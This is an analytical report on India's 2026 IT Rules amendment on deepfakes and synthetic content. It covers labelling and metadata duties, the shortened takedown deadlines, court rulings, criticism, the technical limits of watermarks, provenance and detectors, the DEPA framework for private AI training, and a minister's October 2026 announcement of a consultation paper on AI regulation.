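The definition does not cover AI-written text, as Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* points out. A chatbot's fake court order or false news story therefore needs no label, though the platform must still remove it under the ordinary rules if it is unlawful. Junior IT minister Jitin Prasada nevertheless listed synthetic text among the threats from deepfakes when he described the amendment to the Lok Sabha in August, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

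### Forbidden content, labels and metadata

The amendment requires an intermediary whose service can create or share synthetic content to use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users from making or spreading prohibited kinds. The intermediary must also make sure that all other synthetic content carries a label.

The rules forbid synthetic content that breaks any law, and they list four types this includes: child abuse material, intimate images without consent and other sexual, indecent or vulgar content; false documents and electronic records; material relating to the preparation or procurement of explosives or arms; and false depictions of a person or event that are likely to deceive. Some of these terms are broader than the criminal law. "Vulgar" content, for instance, is not always illegal, and the gazette doesn't make clear whether a vulgar but lawful video is forbidden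 just because the list mentions it.

The October draft required labels on permitted content to cover at least 10% of an image's surface or play during the first 10% of an audio clip, according to Conventus Law's *The New Digital Frontier*. The ministry dropped both minimums. A visual label now has to be prominent and easy to notice, and an audio clip must begin with an audible disclosure.

Where technically feasible, the file must also carry permanent metadata (information stored inside it) or some other technical record of its origin. The record includes a unique identifier for the service that made or altered the content. The text does not require it to identify the user, which matters for activists and satirists who work anonymously. Intermediaries must not let anyone remove or hide the label or the metadata. This duty extends to services that only let people share synthetic content, so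 it affects social networks as well as AI tools. Many networks strip metadata when they compress files.

### User declarations and platform checks

"Significant" social media intermediaries, those with more than five million registered users in India, have further duties. Before publishing a user's content, they must ask the user whether it is synthetic. They must then check the answer by technical means and label the content if either the user or the check indicates that it is synthetic.

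A false declaration by a user does not automatically make the platform liable. The gazette limits the duty to "reasonable and proportionate" measures, and treats a platform as having failed if it knowingly permitted, promoted or failed to act on content that breaks the rules. A network should therefore keep its protection if its sensible detector misses a new type of fake, but probably not if it switches the detector off to save money. The standard for reasonable measures will depend on how well detectors work.

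The ministry also now requires large platforms to use automated tools to find child abuse material, depictions of rape, and exact copies of content that they have removed on official orders. Previously, platforms only had to "endeavour" to do so.

### The removal deadlines

The best-known change, shorter deadlines for removing content, was not in the October draft. The ministry added it when it notified the final rules, and it applies to all unlawful content, whether or not it was made with AI. Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026) and Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* set out the new deadlines.

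| What starts the clock | Old deadline | Deadline since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, a sexual act, impersonation or morphed images of a person | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Complaint seeking removal of certain other prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Other complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

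A complaint from an ordinary user never triggers the three-hour deadline, though press reports often apply it to every deepfake. The two-hour deadline is the one a victim can use without involving a court or an official.

Some later coverage also misstates the rules' status. In August, six months after the deadlines took effect, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) described them as changes the ministry had suggested.

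### One fake video, from upload to removal

Suppose a man uses a face-swapping app to put a colleague into a sexual video and posts it on a large social network at nine in the morning.

The app should have refused. If its maker counts as an intermediary, it must try to block sexual images made without consent and warn users that making them can lead to prosecution. The man may have avoided these safeguards by running a free model on his own computer.

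When he uploads the video, the network asks whether it is synthetic, and he answers no. The network's detector should check his answer. If the detector recognises a sexual deepfake, the network has to block the video, because a label would not make it lawful. In this example, the detector misses the deepfake and the video goes up without a label.

At noon the colleague finds the video and complains, or someone complains on her behalf. The network has until two o'clock to take all reasonable and practicable steps to remove the video or block access to it. It does not have to wait for a police report or a court order. It can also suspend the man's account, while keeping the evidence, and tell the victim who he is where the law allows. If the law requires the offence to be reported, as with sexual abuse of a child, the network must report it to the authorities.

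If the network refuses, she can appeal within 30 days to a Grievance Appellate Committee, a government-appointed panel created under the 2022 amendment to the IT Rules. She can also ask a court or an authorised official to order removal, and the network would have three hours to comply with such an order.

Copies of the video are harder to deal with. Platforms have to search for identical content only when they removed the original because of an official order, and her complaint was not an official order. Even after an order, this duty would not cover a cropped or mirrored version, because it is not an exact copy. She would have to complain separately to each other website, and the company that runs an encrypted messaging service cannot see the video there.

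If a fake video of a riot showed no identifiable person, nobody could claim to have been impersonated, so a user's complaint would at best get a response within 36 hours. Quick removal would depend on an official seeing the video and sending a notice.

### Losing safe harbour

A platform that breaks these duties loses its safe harbour but faces no fixed fine. L. Murugan, the junior minister for information and broadcasting, reminded the Lok Sabha of this on 5 August, according to Prokerala's *Govt to ensure internet remains free from obscene content, deepfakes* (2026). The amendment also states that "information" used for an unlawful act includes synthetic content. Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability* notes that platforms therefore cannot argue that AI-made material falls outside the usual liability rules.

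Active filtering created a legal problem because Section 79 protects some intermediaries only if they do not select or modify the content they carry. A platform that scans and deletes videos could appear to be selecting them. MeitY tried to solve this by stating that removing content in compliance with the rules does not breach those conditions. Its statement does not mention labelling, although a label arguably modifies a user's video more directly than removal does. The courts would decide both questions, though they would probably not punish a platform for adding a label that the government requires.

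### Later changes in 2026

The ministry corrected the amendment within weeks. In two places, the amendment had cited India's code of criminal procedure when it should have cited the penal code, which defines the offences. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), dated 26 February, added the missing reference and did not change the platforms' duties.

MeitY's draft Second Amendment, published on 30 March, would make the ministry's advisories binding on platforms and also covers oversight of digital media. The ministry gave people until 14 April to comment and promised to keep their submissions confidential, according to the notice reproduced by TaxGuru (2026). Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to criticise the ministry, but it also means nobody else can check which arguments the ministry accepted.

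The ministry extended the deadline to 29 April. On 21 April it added a proposal on labels and extended the deadline again, to 7 May, ThePrint reported. A visual label would have to stay clearly visible "throughout the duration of the content". At present a platform can argue that a notice in the opening seconds of a video is prominent enough, but anyone can remove that notice by cutting the opening, which wouldn't remove a continuous label. The wording quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Govt proposes stricter AI norms* (2026) changes only the requirement for visual displays, so a voice clip would still need only an opening disclosure, which is just as easy to remove.

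The ministry had not notified the second draft by late August, Hindustan Times reported, and the talks in November about amending section 79 could lead to changes that supersede it.

### Enforcement so far

The strongest known action against a platform over deepfakes is still the order to X about Grok, which came before the amendment. No court appears to have ruled that a platform lost safe harbour for breaking the February rules. The lack of such a ruling is weak evidence of how many platforms comply, since companies may avoid one by removing deepfakes within two hours of a demand.

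When members of Parliament asked about deepfakes, ministers mostly described the rules and the government's training and research. On 30 July Prasada reported 13 approved projects on responsible AI, including tools for detecting fake voices and video, and 6,650 cybersecurity workshops that had reached more than 1.137 million people, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026). These numbers measure effort, but to judge the deadlines, the public would need to know how many complaints platforms received, how many they resolved within two hours, and how often they removed lawful content. In October Vaishnaw said deepfakes were still improving and would be a major subject of the consultation paper, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

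### What the courts have done

Celebrities have won protection mostly through lawsuits. India has no statute on the use of a person's likeness, so judges have built "personality rights" out of privacy, trademark and copyright law. In September 2023 the Delhi High Court barred a group of websites and unidentified people from using the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image, voice and catchphrase without permission, including through AI. The judge said that free speech still protects genuine satire, parody and criticism of famous people.

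The Bombay High Court went further in July 2024, in a case brought by the singer Arijit Singh. It found in an interim order that offering an AI tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's without the celebrity's permission violates their rights. That reasoning applies to the tool's maker, whom the IT Rules may not cover. But the court issued the order before a full trial, and a singer's voice has obvious commercial value, unlike a schoolteacher's.

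Similar suits multiplied in 2025. In September the actors Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and Abhishek Bachchan won orders from the Delhi High Court to take down AI-made videos and unauthorised merchandise. They also sought damages from Google and others, and safeguards against the use of such videos on YouTube to train AI models. Court orders like these can cover future uploads and unknown offenders, so a celebrity need not sue again over each new link. Few ordinary victims can pay for such a case. Companies other than platforms also face legal risk, and India Briefing's *Deepfake Governance in India* (2026) advises businesses to assess their exposure under consumer protection and intellectual property law as well as the IT Rules.

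The lawyer Chaitanya Rohilla and the journalist Rajat Sharma filed public interest petitions asking the Delhi High Court to make the government act on deepfakes. In November 2024, the court told the government to name the members of a committee to study the problem.

In the main case on removal orders, X challenged Sahyog, a government portal through which officials and police send removal notices to platforms. X argued that the portal allowed censorship without the safeguards of the IT Act's blocking procedure. The Karnataka High Court rejected the challenge in September 2025, and X said it would appeal. The February amendment relies on the same kind of notice and leaves much less time to contest it.

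### Objections and the government's replies

Critics mainly fear that platforms will delete lawful speech. Three hours gives a person little time to check whether a video is real and a notice is valid, so platforms will rely on software. Singh lists parody, satire and political commentary among the speech likely to be removed. Bordoloi (2026), in *The 3-Hour Countdown*, described a free-speech "firestorm" on the day the rules took effect. The way the rules treat platforms makes this fear reasonable. A platform that removes a video late risks losing its safe harbour, but the amendment expressly protects one that removes a video in compliance with the rules, and no penalty applies if the video turns out to be lawful.

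Singh reports that officials reply that 36 hours was too long once a video had gone viral. They are right, and the case for two hours is especially strong for intimate images, which rarely have any public value and are usually easy to recognise. The case is weaker for official notices. DW, the German broadcaster, points out that authorities can order the removal of content that is illegal under any Indian law, including laws on national security and public order. Whether content breaks these laws often depends on context, so a platform may need legal advice more than detection software. The government has added some safeguards. A notice must give reasons and come from an officer it has authorised in writing, and a police officer who issues one must hold at least the rank of deputy inspector general. But these officers all work for the executive, and none has to hear from the person who posted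 the content.

The rules have no specific exemption for satire. The ban on false depictions covers only those "likely to deceive", so an obvious joke with a label should be safe. But political satire often works by looking real for a few seconds, and a label throughout the video would spoil the effect. The ministry's FAQ gives examples of harmless editing and educational use, according to Outlook Money's *AI assisted content for educational purpose clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* (2026). However, MeitY's *IT Act & Rules* states that the FAQ has no legal force, so a satirist cannot rely on it in court.

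Small platforms do not have to collect or verify declarations, which is the government's best answer to complaints about cost. They must still meet the deadlines, and any service that lets people share synthetic media must also handle labels, metadata and forbidden content. A company with three employees in one time zone cannot easily answer a 3 a.m. complaint within two hours. Large companies also had difficulties because they got only ten days to prepare. AMCHAM India's *Trust Traceability and Transparency* (2026), a paper from the American Chamber of Commerce in India, accepted the amendment's aims but argued that several provisions raised practical and legal questions. The ministry had already met one of the industry's more concrete objections by dropping the 10% label.

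The dispute over executive power is the hardest to settle by redrafting the rules. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group that works with video, was concerned that MeitY was starting to regulate AI by amending rules on intermediaries. The IT Act lets the government define due diligence, but it is less clear that this power extends to deciding what AI tools may produce. The ministry also left the shorter deadlines out of the draft, so the public could not comment on the most disputed part of the amendment.

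The March draft strengthened this objection. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, said the draft would create a "sweeping power" to issue binding instruments, according to ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms' compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026). SFLC.in (2026), a legal advocacy group, asked the ministry to withdraw the whole draft. The government called its changes "clarificatory and procedural", but Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) disputed that description. The change is substantive if a platform can lose its legal protection for ignoring an advisory that it could safely ignore before. Such a rule would have made the permission advisory of March 2024, which the ministry withdrew after two weeks, binding on intermediaries from its first day.

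### What the rules leave uncovered

The maker of an AI generation tool has duties under these rules only if it counts as an intermediary. X is an intermediary, and it offered Grok inside its own network. A company that sells only an image generator may not be one, in which case the rules do not require it to label its images or block sexual deepfakes. The gap is larger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer does not operate the service that makes the fake and the user can remove the model's safeguards. The rules also do not require testing before a tool is released, so a regulator may first learn that a safeguard is missing when victims report it.

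Victims can get a deepfake removed and sometimes learn the name of the person responsible, but the amendment gives them no right to compensation. They can sue for defamation or breach of privacy if they can identify the maker and afford a case that may last for years. Section 45 of the IT Act allows compensation of up to ₹10 lakh (one million rupees) from a company that breaks a rule for which the Act sets no separate penalty. A platform would argue that breaking the IT Rules already has a consequence, the loss of safe harbour, which still leaves the victim to prove that the platform itself acted unlawfully. The rules help even less when someone loses their savings to a cloned voice on the telephone, because by the time they complain there is often no post to remove and the money has gone.

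## What a techno-legal approach means and whether it works

Indian officials call pairing legal duties with technical measures a "techno-legal" approach. For example, a rule requiring a label on every realistic AI video depends on software that can add the label, keep it attached and detect when it is missing.

### Two claims in one phrase

The AI Governance Guidelines, drafted by a MeitY committee, define a techno-legal approach as building legal requirements into a system's design, so that "digital architecture enforces what law requires". The committee based the approach on Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which Indians use to send money between bank accounts by phone. It wanted technical measures to support laws and voluntary commitments. It recommended these measures mainly where the legal objective is clear and many people would benefit,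 and thought they tend to work best when they have already been tested.

The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (2026) released a white paper on the techno-legal approach on 23 January. It explains policy options and has no legal force. The office argued that traditional "command-and-control" laws cannot keep up with systems that adapt, spread quickly and cross borders, according to a summary by Independent Directors Databank (2026). It proposed safeguards at five stages: collecting data, protecting data in use, training and assessing a model, running the model, and controlling AI agents. It also distinguished the users of an AI system from its "subjects", as AMLEGALS's *Top 14 Insights from “Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance”* notes. A person whose welfare claim an algorithm rejects is a subject, and may never see the screen where a user would read a warning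 or give consent.

Around the time of the February 2026 summit, Vaishnaw said that containing AI's harms "cannot be achieved merely through regulation or by passing a law". He repeated the point when he announced the consultation paper in October, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).

These statements claim that law alone cannot govern AI and that engineers can build compliance into systems. The first claim is true, but it is also true of road safety and banking, which still need statutes. The second matters more for the consultation paper, and it holds much better for some systems than for others. Banks on the UPI network enforce its rules by rejecting any payment that breaks them. The internet has no such checkpoint, and a video plays whether or not it has a label or watermark. Sood's office accepted part of this problem when it warned that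 AI deployment would probably keep outpacing safeguards until the technical mechanisms work at scale, according to DT Next's *Flagging governance risks*.

### Visible labels

A visible label is text or an icon showing that AI made or altered the content. The tool that generates a video can draw the label into the picture, or a platform can display it beside the post. A label in the picture stays in every copy unless someone crops or covers it. A label beside the post is lost when someone downloads the video and forwards it on WhatsApp. The platform also has to know that the video is synthetic, which it learns from the uploader, hidden marks in the file or a detector.

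Platforms often fail to label AI-made content. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on several large platforms in 2025. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them, and Google and Meta failed to label some content made with their own AI tools.

Even when a label appears, it may not undo the harm. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, psychologists at the University of Bristol, published three experiments in 2026 in which participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Some read a warning beforehand that the video was fake. Many of those who believed the warning still relied on the video when judging whether the person was guilty. The experiments were conducted online with a few hundred people each, so they provide little evidence of how Indian voters or students would react, but they weaken the assumption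 that telling viewers a video is fake protects them.

Labelling only some synthetic content can also mislead people. Tech Policy Press' *Building Trust in Synthetic Media Through Responsible AI Governance* points out that people may trust unlabelled content more once they are used to seeing labels. If a platform labels a third of synthetic videos, viewers may be more likely to believe the other two thirds.

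### Signed provenance metadata

The main technical standard for provenance metadata, which records where a file came from, is the work of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Companies usually present these records to the public as "Content Credentials". The process has four steps:

1. The AI tool or camera writes a record, called a manifest, of what it did, for example that it generated an image with AI.
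2. It calculates a hash of the content, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the content, and adds the hash to the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for identities online, has confirmed whose key it is.
4. A platform or viewer's software checks the signature, recalculates the hash and compares the two codes. If they match, nobody has changed the content since the tool signed it.

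Editing software that supports the standard adds a new signed entry for each change, so a newspaper could trace a picture from the camera to the page.

A valid record from an AI tool is strong evidence that a file is synthetic, but a missing record is almost no evidence either way, because most cameras and programs do not create one and many platforms remove it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches Content Credentials, and uploaded it to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, in a notice in the description, where few people look.

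The *Post* and Indicator both ran their tests before India's ban on removing the metadata took effect in February 2026. Anyone with a few accounts could check whether platforms now keep the metadata for Indian users, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

The signature is also only as reliable as the people and devices that hold the keys. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its image authentication service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could sign an inauthentic picture. India had a broader problem with digital certificates in October 2026, when eight keys belonging to the certificate authority eMudhra were compromised and the government formed a team to investigate, Business Standard reported. Someone who obtains a signing key can attach a false record that passes every check until the authority revokes the key.

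Even a valid signature proves only who signed the record and that the file has not changed, so a real photograph with a false caption can still have valid credentials. Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* therefore recommends giving people detailed information about a file's origin as well as simple "AI-generated" labels.

### Watermarks in the content

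A watermark hides the signal in the picture or sound itself, so it can survive when a platform deletes the metadata. The generator makes many changes, too small to see or hear, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. A checker with the key measures how closely a file follows the pattern.

Suppose the checker examines 1,000 places in an image. In an unmarked image, about 500 will match the pattern by chance, with a standard deviation of about 16. If 600 match, the result is more than six standard deviations above chance, which would happen in fewer than one unmarked image in a billion. If editing destroys much of the pattern and only 530 places match, the result is no longer conclusive, because about one unmarked image in 35 would score that high. Watermarks therefore usually become harder to detect gradually, and their designers have to choose between a stronger mark that may affect quality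 and a weaker one that editing can erase.

Most modern watermarks can survive some compression, resizing and colour correction, but they hold up less well under harsher treatment. In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), Yizhu Wen and colleagues tested nine audio schemes against 22 types of distortion, including changes to the signal, re-recording through the air and processing by other AI systems, and no scheme survived all of them. This matters in India because fraudsters use cloned voices in phone calls, which compress sound heavily.

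Deliberate attacks remove watermarks even more effectively. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo built a tool that attacks image watermarks without information about how they were made. After the attack, even the most resistant watermark they tested could be detected in at most 43% of images. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes the opposite danger, that someone can manipulate these signals to make a genuine photograph appear synthetic. A politician photographed doing something wrong could then cite the watermark as proof that the photograph is fake.

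Many tools add no watermark. Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used AI image generators for *Missing the Mark* (2025) and found that only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and 18% visibly labelled deepfakes. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can choose whether to mark its output. A checker generally detects only the marks it was designed for, so a platform would need access to many companies' checkers.

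### Detectors

A detector looks for signs of AI generation in files that carry no mark. Its developers train a model on large collections of real and fake media until it can tell them apart. The model scores each new file, and the platform treats files that score above a threshold it has chosen as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files.

Detectors do well on fakes that resemble their training data and much worse on others. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), by Nuria Chandra and colleagues, tested leading open-source detectors on deepfakes that people shared online in 2024, in 52 languages. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine file. Perfect detection gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Compared with older benchmarks, AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for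 images, which leaves a detector that was nearly perfect on those benchmarks close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

Generators and detectors have both improved a great deal since 2024, but developers can train detectors on a new generator's output only after it exists, so the newest fakes tend to be the hardest to catch. General chatbots are no substitute for detectors. In January 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, showed three chatbots Sora videos without the visible watermark. Gemini failed to identify 78% of them as AI-made, ChatGPT 92.5% and Grok 95%.

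There is less evidence for Indian languages. Divya Sharma and colleagues wrote in *IndicSynth* (2025) that detectors trained on speech in one language become less accurate in others, and that most training data is in English or Chinese. To help close the gap, they built a collection of about 4,000 hours of synthetic speech in 12 Indian languages. The collection gives developers better material, but it doesn't measure how often a platform's current detector would misjudge a Bhojpuri voice note recorded on a cheap phone. A platform that relies on one national accuracy figure could overlook higher error rates for speakers of smaller languages.

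### How many flags would be wrong

Accuracy also depends on how common fakes are among the files a detector scans. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine files, which would be a good result on unfamiliar material. A platform uses it to scan a million uploads, of which 1,000 are fake.

The detector catches 900 fakes and misses 100. It also flags 2% of the 999,000 genuine files, which is 19,980. Of its 20,880 flags, about 96% are wrong. If the platform removed everything the detector flagged, it would delete 22 genuine posts for every fake. The same detector gives very different results in other settings:

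| What the platform scans | Fakes | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million uploads, 1 in 1,000 fake | 1,000 | 900 | 19,980 | 96% |
| 1 million uploads, 1 in 10 fake | 100,000 | 90,000 | 18,000 | 17% |
| 1,000 user complaints, half about real fakes | 500 | 450 | 10 | 2% |

The bottom row shows why detectors are more useful for checking complaints than for searching everything: the people complaining have already done most of the sorting. The middle row is closer to the labelling duty, which also covers harmless content and so involves far more uploads. A wrong label also does less damage than a wrong removal, though perhaps not for a journalist whose genuine footage is labelled "AI-generated".

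A better detector helps, but when fakes are rare, many of the files it flags can still be genuine. If the detector in the first example wrongly flagged 0.1% of genuine files instead of 2%, it would still produce 999 wrong flags alongside its 900 correct ones.

### India's own detection projects

The government pays for research on these tools through the "Safe and Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission. Public money goes to the Indian Institutes of Technology and other institutions for work on deepfakes, privacy and cybersecurity, as Construction World's *India Unveils Risk-Based AI Governance Framework* reports. The mission chose eight projects in 2024 and five more in 2025. Three of the 2025 projects deal with deepfakes:

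- Saakshya, by IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras, uses several AI agents together to detect deepfakes and support decisions about them.
- AI Vishleshak, by IIT Mandi and the forensic service of Himachal Pradesh, looks for fake audio and video and for forged handwritten signatures. Its developers aim to make it explain its findings and resist attempts to fool it.
- IIT Kharagpur is building a system to detect cloned voices in real time.

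MeitY separately funded FakeCheck, a desktop program from the state computing centre C-DAC that works offline, and gave it to some police agencies to try out.

The choice of projects makes sense. A forensic service needs a tool that can explain its result, because a court can't examine the reasoning behind a score alone. Real-time voice detection could warn people during a fraudulent call, before they send money. But the government has published little about how accurate these tools are on new deepfakes or across Indian languages, and without error rates nobody can do the calculation above for them. The AI Safety Institute could test the tools on material their developers have never seen and publish the results for each language.

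### DEPA for AI training

The government's most ambitious techno-legal project is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which is meant to let developers train models on records held by hospitals, banks and public agencies without receiving copies. These records could train useful models, but handing them over would expose patients and customers.

DEPA began as a way for people to share their own data. The government think tank NITI Aayog set it out for discussion in *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture* (2020). Under the Account Aggregator system, which launched in 2021, a person can let a lender see their bank statements for a stated purpose and period. The version for training machine learning models handles records in bulk, after the data holder has removed names and other identifiers. *Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for Training Machine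 Learning (ML) Models*, by Sundaram, Vaswani and colleagues, proposes this version as a complement to privacy laws.

Krishnan unveiled the handbook in Bengaluru on 30 October 2026, according to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026). Some reports, including Webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026), date the launch to 31 October because the official release came out that day. MeitY wrote the handbook with the iSPIRT Foundation, a technology think tank whose volunteers developed DEPA.

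Suppose a start-up wants to train a model to spot tuberculosis on chest scans from several hospitals:

1. The hospitals remove identifying details and list descriptions of their datasets on a data exchange platform.
2. The start-up and the hospitals sign an electronic contract that states, in a form a computer can read, which data the start-up may use and for what.
3. The training takes place in a "confidential clean room", an isolated computing environment that can prove cryptographically that nobody has tampered with it, as iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training* explains.
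4. The software adds random noise during training, so that the finished model reveals very little about any one patient.
5. The start-up receives the model but not the scans, and a log records what data went into it and under which permissions.

The noise follows a mathematical definition called differential privacy. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one patient's record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

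Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can affect the outcome. At ε = 0.1, including a patient raises the probability of any result by at most about 11%. At ε = 5, it could multiply that probability by up to 148, which is a weak guarantee. Repeated use adds up, so two training runs at ε = 0.1 use 0.2 of a patient's "privacy budget". People still have to judge which limit is acceptable for HIV records, because the mathematics only guarantees whatever limit they choose.

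Sood's summary of the design, that "the model travels to the data", is a simplification. iSPIRT's demonstration needs a subscription to Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to iSPIRT's *DEPA for Training*, so the training may happen on rented computers far from the hospital. The design's essential feature is that the developer never gets the raw records.

DEPA resembles UPI because the rules can be enforced at the point of access. The hospital controls the only route to its data, so it can refuse anyone who does not follow them. The techno-legal claim is therefore much more convincing for DEPA than for deepfakes. The Guidelines nevertheless list two limits. Privacy tools can make a model perform worse on some tests, and DEPA does little to control what people do with a model after training. A lender could use the system correctly and still build a model that treats women unfairly. Noise added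 for privacy also tends to hide rare cases first, so a model may lose accuracy for small communities or unusual diseases.

Critics of the handbook said that it serves institutions and model builders and overlooks the people whose records they use. iSPIRT volunteers replied in *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy* that relying on individual consent can ruin medical data. They cited a Canadian stroke registry that had to ask each patient for permission. Among patients who agreed, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not take part, so the registry missed many of the sickest people. The example is a good argument against depending on consent forms in an emergency ward, but it does not settle whether a bank may train a commercial product on its customers' records without asking them. The drafting committee listed the DPDP Act's exceptions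 for research and "legitimate use" among the unanswered questions.

Critics also pointed out that Finland and Britain already have secure environments for health data. iSPIRT answered that India's contribution is a common set of rules for many institutions. It noted that a brain tumour study led by Penn Medicine in the United States required separate agreements with 71 institutions, which took several years to negotiate. Standard contracts could save much of that time if hospitals trust them.

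The handbook estimates that DEPA could add $500 billion in AI-driven value to India's economy by 2030. That figure is hard to believe because the framework is still a draft, and iSPIRT says the reference software is unfinished and should not be used in production.

### Which duties technology can carry

Software can carry out a legal duty when a computer can check whether the duty has been met and whoever runs the software either wants to comply or cannot avoid it. An AI company can label and sign everything its service produces. A platform can preserve metadata and block exact copies of files that a court has already found illegal. A clean room can block programs that the contract does not allow. These duties are precise enough to write into a rule, and a regulator can test them cheaply. MeitY could upload a few hundred marked files to each large platform every month and publish how many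 kept their marks. Indicator and *The Washington Post* ran similar tests with far fewer resources.

Other duties depend on facts outside the file. A detector may correctly identify an intimate video as synthetic, but it cannot determine whether the woman in it agreed. It also cannot reliably tell satire from deceit, or decide whether a hospital or its supplier should pay for a missed tumour. Those decisions need a person with legal authority who hears both sides and gives reasons that someone can challenge on appeal.

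Technical systems also contain choices that engineers should not make alone. A detector's threshold determines how many genuine posts a platform removes to catch one more fake, and the value of ε determines how much privacy a patient gives up for a better model. If the law requires only "reasonable" measures, companies will make these choices themselves, usually in private. A regulator could instead require them to publish their error rates by language and justify their thresholds. A court could then use evidence of how well a measure worked to judge whether it was reasonable.

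## The announcement of 8 October 2026

Vaishnaw made his announcement in New Delhi, at the Indian launch of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). The report argued that poorer countries can benefit from AI without building the largest models, provided they adapt it to their own languages, institutions and data. The bank's chief economist, Michael Kremer, said the same day that India's progress held lessons for other developing countries, according to IANS's *India’s progress in AI holds lessons for wider developing economies* (2026). Vaishnaw promised regulation at an event that was mostly about the benefits of AI, and he also made pledges about computing power in the speech.

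### The words on record

The government does not appear to have published a transcript of Vaishnaw's remarks. News reports quote a few sentences and summarise the rest, and their quotations sometimes differ.

Vaishnaw said he would "request the department to come out with a regulation-focused consultation paper", according to The New Indian Express. He heads that department, so the request was in effect an instruction. His wording suggests that officials had not finished the paper when he gave them a month. Nadkarni reported that in mid-2026 Krishnan had already listed discussions with interested groups and a drafting exercise as the ministry's immediate steps.

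Business Standard quoted Vaishnaw as saying that the paper "will form the basis for the regulations on AI". But the same article referred to "draft regulations", and according to its photo caption, he would announce them within 30 days. A consultation paper differs from draft regulations because it may not contain wording that a company can object to clause by clause. Vaishnaw's words fit a consultation paper, because a document that forms the basis for regulations has to come before them. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) likewise called the paper the foundation of a future framework.

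Most reports, including Rediff's *Government To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper Within A Month* (2026), paraphrased his statement that the time had come for India to have such a framework. A 30-day deadline meant the paper was due by 7 November. By 24 October, EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) gave a vaguer timeframe.

### The subjects he named

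Vaishnaw called safety "the most important point", describing it as "safety related to AI use". Taken literally, this covers what happens when people use an AI product, but not how a company trains and tests a model before release. However, a single spoken phrase is weak evidence of what the paper will exclude. Reports also list cybersecurity, without specifying whether he meant attacks on AI systems or attacks that use them.

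He gave the most detail about deepfakes. He called them a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society", said their quality was improving, and warned that "people get lured into doing wrong things and believing wrong things". In these quoted remarks he spoke about deception and did not mention fake sexual images. He also did not say where the February rules had fallen short or which of them he would change.

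Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* gives the fullest account of what Vaishnaw said about psychological risks. It reports that he linked AI to "certain psychological disorders" and indicated that the consultation would examine them. He did not name a disorder, product or age group, so his remarks would fit either a ban on companion chatbots for children or a short warning on every chatbot.

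Vaishnaw also wanted the paper to cover skilling and, according to Business Standard, reskilling, which means training people whose jobs change. The reports don't give a budget or a number of people to train. Skilling is an odd subject for a paper on regulation, because governments usually provide training by funding it. A rule that employers must retrain workers before replacing them with software, for example, would be regulation, but nobody reported that he proposed one.

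Vaishnaw also left the meaning of inclusion open. He said that AI should leave no section of society behind, which could mean services in more Indian languages, designs that disabled people can use, tests for bias or help for displaced workers. Each of these would need a different rule.

The announcement explained the human-first approach in one sentence, which two newspapers reported differently. The New Indian Express wrote that humanity has to be the most important part "of change that has happened", while Free Press Journal had "of this aspect". Neither version specifies what a company should do. The "people first" principle in the Guidelines, which calls for human control, is more concrete.

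### Why a law alone would not be enough

Vaishnaw said that the government had "always maintained that AI cannot be regulated by just having a law". This means that a law is not enough by itself, but it is easy to misread as meaning that India does not need one. In June he had said that "there is a requirement for a new law" (Azdhan, *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law*, 2026), and he was already consulting industry about it (exchange4media, *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*, 2026).

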